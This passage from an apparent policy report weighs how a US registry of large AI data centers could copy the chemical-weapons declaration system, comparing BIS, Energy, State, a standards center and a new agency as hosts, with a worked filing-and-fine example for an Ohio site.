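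More than one department already speaks for the United States on chips. BIS helped negotiate the two Gulf deals. Under its November rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the licensing list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, so Commerce can leave State out. The chemical Act made State the contact point. If Congress wanted State to have that role for compute, it would have to say so in the law, or Commerce would probably keep the role it has built up.

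### Two departments checking each other

A list of the country's largest computing facilities would be valuable to rival companies, foreign spies and a government that wanted to pressure an AI developer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, warn that verification can concentrate information and power. One of their safeguards is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The chemical system similarly divides enforcement between BIS, which investigates, and the Secretary of State, who signs the penalty.

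Steps that involve several agencies take time, however. The chemical calendar leaves 29 to 59 days between a company's deadline at BIS and the government's deadline at the OPCW. Scher and colleagues want registers updated at least every 90 days, so the same interval would take up a third to two-thirds of each quarter. The delay is easy to fix for filings, since BIS already sends routine corrections to the OPCW itself, but harder to fix for rules. The government has used three definitions of a large computing cluster or data center since 2023, and under the chemical model State would have had to approve each change in coordination with several other departments. A compute law could give State 30 days to object, after which Commerce could go ahead.

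The chemical system's checks mostly stop Commerce from acting badly and do little when it fails to act. State can reject a rule, but under the current procedure it opens a penalty case only when BIS asks. A similar problem arose recently with chips. According to RedState, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State and two others had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company Commerce had been investigating since 2024, but that Commerce "has the pen". BIS listed the company on 23 November 2026.

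The November rule shows one way to get around a reluctant agency. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. But the White House will not always be willing to step in this way, and it is least likely to do so over a late form.

A registry is more likely to fail through neglect, with nobody following up on missing filings, than through abuse. The second department should therefore be able to start cases as well as stop them. It should also see proposed changes before they are made. Several agencies already review export licenses, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that consulting them before BIS changes or removes license conditions would make decisions reflect security risks more fully.

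### How far chips resemble chemicals

A compute registry would work much like the UDOC rule, which depends on what a site could make. The largest sites would be easier to find, however. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a data center large enough to train the most advanced models, because its power use and size would show up in grid data and satellite images.

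A compute threshold would be harder to set than a chemical one, because thirty tons of phosphorus trichloride could do as much harm today as in 1997, but the danger posed by a given amount of computing power keeps changing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, points out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power that goes into the largest models has doubled about every six months. Any fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary facilities, which is a reason to raise it. Chemical regulators face neither pressure, so they can leave a threshold in place for decades.

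Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limits regularly, using tests of what new models can do. A compute law would need to give some agency the power to revise them, because Congress could not do so often enough.

Chemical production happens at a fixed site, but an AI developer can spread a training run over several smaller clusters or rent chips in another country. Rahman studied this kind of evasion and recommends registering clusters that exceed a threshold for computing speed, memory or both. BIS's rule on linked data centers would cover some of the same cases, as long as someone notices that the data centers are linked.

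The most important difference is that software can change what a data center does without changing anything an inspector can see. A chemical company that switches products may have to clean tanks and change pipes, but a cloud provider can move thousands of chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model within hours. BIS has already had to deal with this abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that under the November rule, chips already installed in a foreign data center can need a new authorization if their use changes. An annual form can record how much computing power a site has, but it can't reliably record what the site is doing with it.

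Inspecting a chemical plant may reveal how it makes its product, but inspecting a data center could expose the records of thousands of customers. Some commercial cloud companies also run classified work for the government. If a compute law copied the chemical rule that a site counts as private when a private company controls it, a commercial data center with a classified customer would come under Commerce's authority and, under a treaty, be open to foreign inspectors.

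This is a strong objection to inspections that check how customers use the chips, but a weak one to a registry of addresses, power capacity and chip counts, because nobody has to read a customer's data to count servers. For classified work, the agency using the chips could report a total to someone with the right clearance. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could eventually check what data centers do without seeing the models or the data, but that many of the tools don't exist yet.

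### What the AI papers take from the OPCW

Papers on AI agreements draw more on the Convention's inspections than on its domestic implementation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes visits to declared data centers, including challenge inspections at short notice, and describes how the OPCW varies the length and intensity of its inspections with the danger of the chemicals. Domestic implementation comes up mainly in *Governing dual-use technologies*, which mentions the duty to set up a National Authority, and in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, which refers to the 1998 Act.

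Scher and colleagues also depart furthest from the OPCW model. Their treaty would begin with the United States and China, which do not trust each other, and would support each country's own efforts to check on the other. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, whereas the OPCW's international staff visit most sites rarely and for about a day. Under such a treaty, intelligence agencies would help find the chips, so State and Commerce would do only part of the work.

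Rahman would include memory in the test for registration, while Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to base the test on a count of operations and leave memory for secondary checks. They disagree less than this suggests, because Rahman means how much memory the chips have and Al Ramiah and colleagues mean how fast the chips can access it. A registry could ask for both figures and use only one to decide who must file.

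They also differ on how to find undeclared sites. The chemical system allows challenge inspections, but no member appears to have ever used one. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks, and suggest protected whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence for both. These methods need no new technology, and Congress could add a whistleblower program to a domestic registry without waiting for a treaty.

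Ansari is more cautious about technology. He finds that the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures reported by companies, with no independent technical way to check them. Meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. BIS completed one survey under Biden's 2023 order and never finished its rule, so Ansari goes too far in taking the order as proof that governments can administer reporting on computing power. Chemical declarations are better evidence that this kind of reporting can work.

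The choice of host depends on whether the agency would collect more than compute registrations, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* differs from the chemical model on this point. It treats reports on large data centers as one of four duties on AI companies, alongside notices of training runs, information on security and the results of safety tests. An agency would need people who understand AI models to collect all four, but not to register only buildings and chips.

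### One data center, from filing to fine

If Congress copied the chemical model, it could require sites to file declarations above BIS's threshold of 12 million units and allow inspections above ten times that amount, as for Schedule 2 chemicals. A company in Ohio with 5,000 H100s, or about 79 million units, would then tell BIS by 3 September 2027 that it expected to stay between 12 and 120 million units in 2028.

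In January 2028 the company decides to open a second hall on 1 June, which will bring the site to 50,000 chips, or about 790 million units. It must tell BIS by 17 May, 15 days before the hall opens. BIS checks the form and records the site as open to inspection. Under the Convention, this information would go to The Hague. Without a treaty covering compute, it stays in BIS's files, and no inspector comes unless the new law lets BIS send its own.

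If a treaty did exist and inspectors had 24 hours, as they do at most chemical sites, they would face 6,250 servers with eight chips each. They could not open them all, but a random sample would be enough. If a tenth of the servers held different chips from those the company had declared, inspectors who opened 45 at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of those servers. They could also do a version of the material balance, in which the chips on site in January plus deliveries should equal the chips in use plus any spares, sales and scrap.

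This would confirm the size of the site, but the inspectors might learn little about its use. If the company rents the second hall to an AI developer, the company's staff may know only how much the developer pays and how much power it uses. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would cause false alarms.

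Now suppose that the company deliberately sends nothing in May. BIS would have to prove that the omission was willful, and the Secretary of State would have to sign a penalty of at most $9,624. The chips cost about $1.6 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The building, power supply and cooling might add $650 million, assuming $10 million for each of the 65 megawatts that the chips and servers draw. The site would therefore cost about $2.2 billion, roughly 230,000 times the fine. The $10 million is a rough assumption, but the fine would still be tiny compared with the cost of the site if the true figure were half or double that.

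According to one summary of the GRID Act, the bill's minimum fine is $1 million a day. At that rate, the fines would reach 1 percent of the site's cost after 22 days, which is enough for a company to notice. A court order to file, which the chemical Act also allows, might work faster.

### Five possible hosts

The table compares BIS with four alternatives. "AI standards center" in the table refers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also in Commerce. The center mainly tests AI models with companies that agree to take part.

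| | BIS | AI standards center | Energy | State | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Chip and export specialists, after many departures | Specialists in testing AI models | Supercomputer engineers at the National Laboratories | Treaty specialists | None at first |
| Legal powers | Export controls and defense industry surveys | None to compel filings | Energy surveys, for statistics only | Registration of arms makers | Whatever Congress grants |
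| Ties to industry | Chipmakers, exporters and some data centers abroad | AI developers | Utilities and data center builders | Arms makers | None at first |
| Conflicts of interest | Also promotes chip exports and runs smuggling cases | Needs developers' goodwill | Owns supercomputers and promotes AI | May put diplomacy first | Fewest |
| Secrecy | Handles company secrets daily | Handles unreleased models | Long experience with classified work | Would also have to share data abroad | Must build its own systems |
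| Permanence | Established, but with high turnover | Began in 2023 without its own law | Cabinet department | Cabinet department | Depends on its law and budget |

The State Department is the weakest choice to collect registrations. It could run a registry, since it already registers American arms makers, but it has few people who know data centers, and the chemical system works without companies sending State their forms. The standards center understands models, but it depends on companies' cooperation, and developers might stop volunteering their models for tests if the same office could fine them.

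A new agency would have the fewest conflicts, but it would start with no staff, no secure systems and no relationship with the companies. Even using existing departments, the United States took nearly three years to file its first chemical declarations. A new agency would make the most sense if the registry were part of a wider system of AI regulation, and very little sense if Congress only wanted a list of facilities.

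That leaves BIS and Energy. Energy is better at secrecy and has more engineers with relevant skills, since its laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. It could also build on EIA's work on data centers, although EIA could not hand over answers it had collected for statistics. But Energy wants more data centers built, including on its own land, and it would have to count its own machines. BIS has the better counting rules, expertise in chips and 26 years of practice with declarations. Its weaknesses are turnover, politics and a budget that rewards fines.

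BIS is the better host for a list of buildings and chips, but only if Congress funds a separate registry office whose resources the Secretary of Commerce cannot divert to export cases. The standards center could advise on thresholds, as it is in the same department. If the government wanted to check what the chips were doing, the Department of Energy would be the better host, because inspections would then require engineers and security clearances more than experience with forms.
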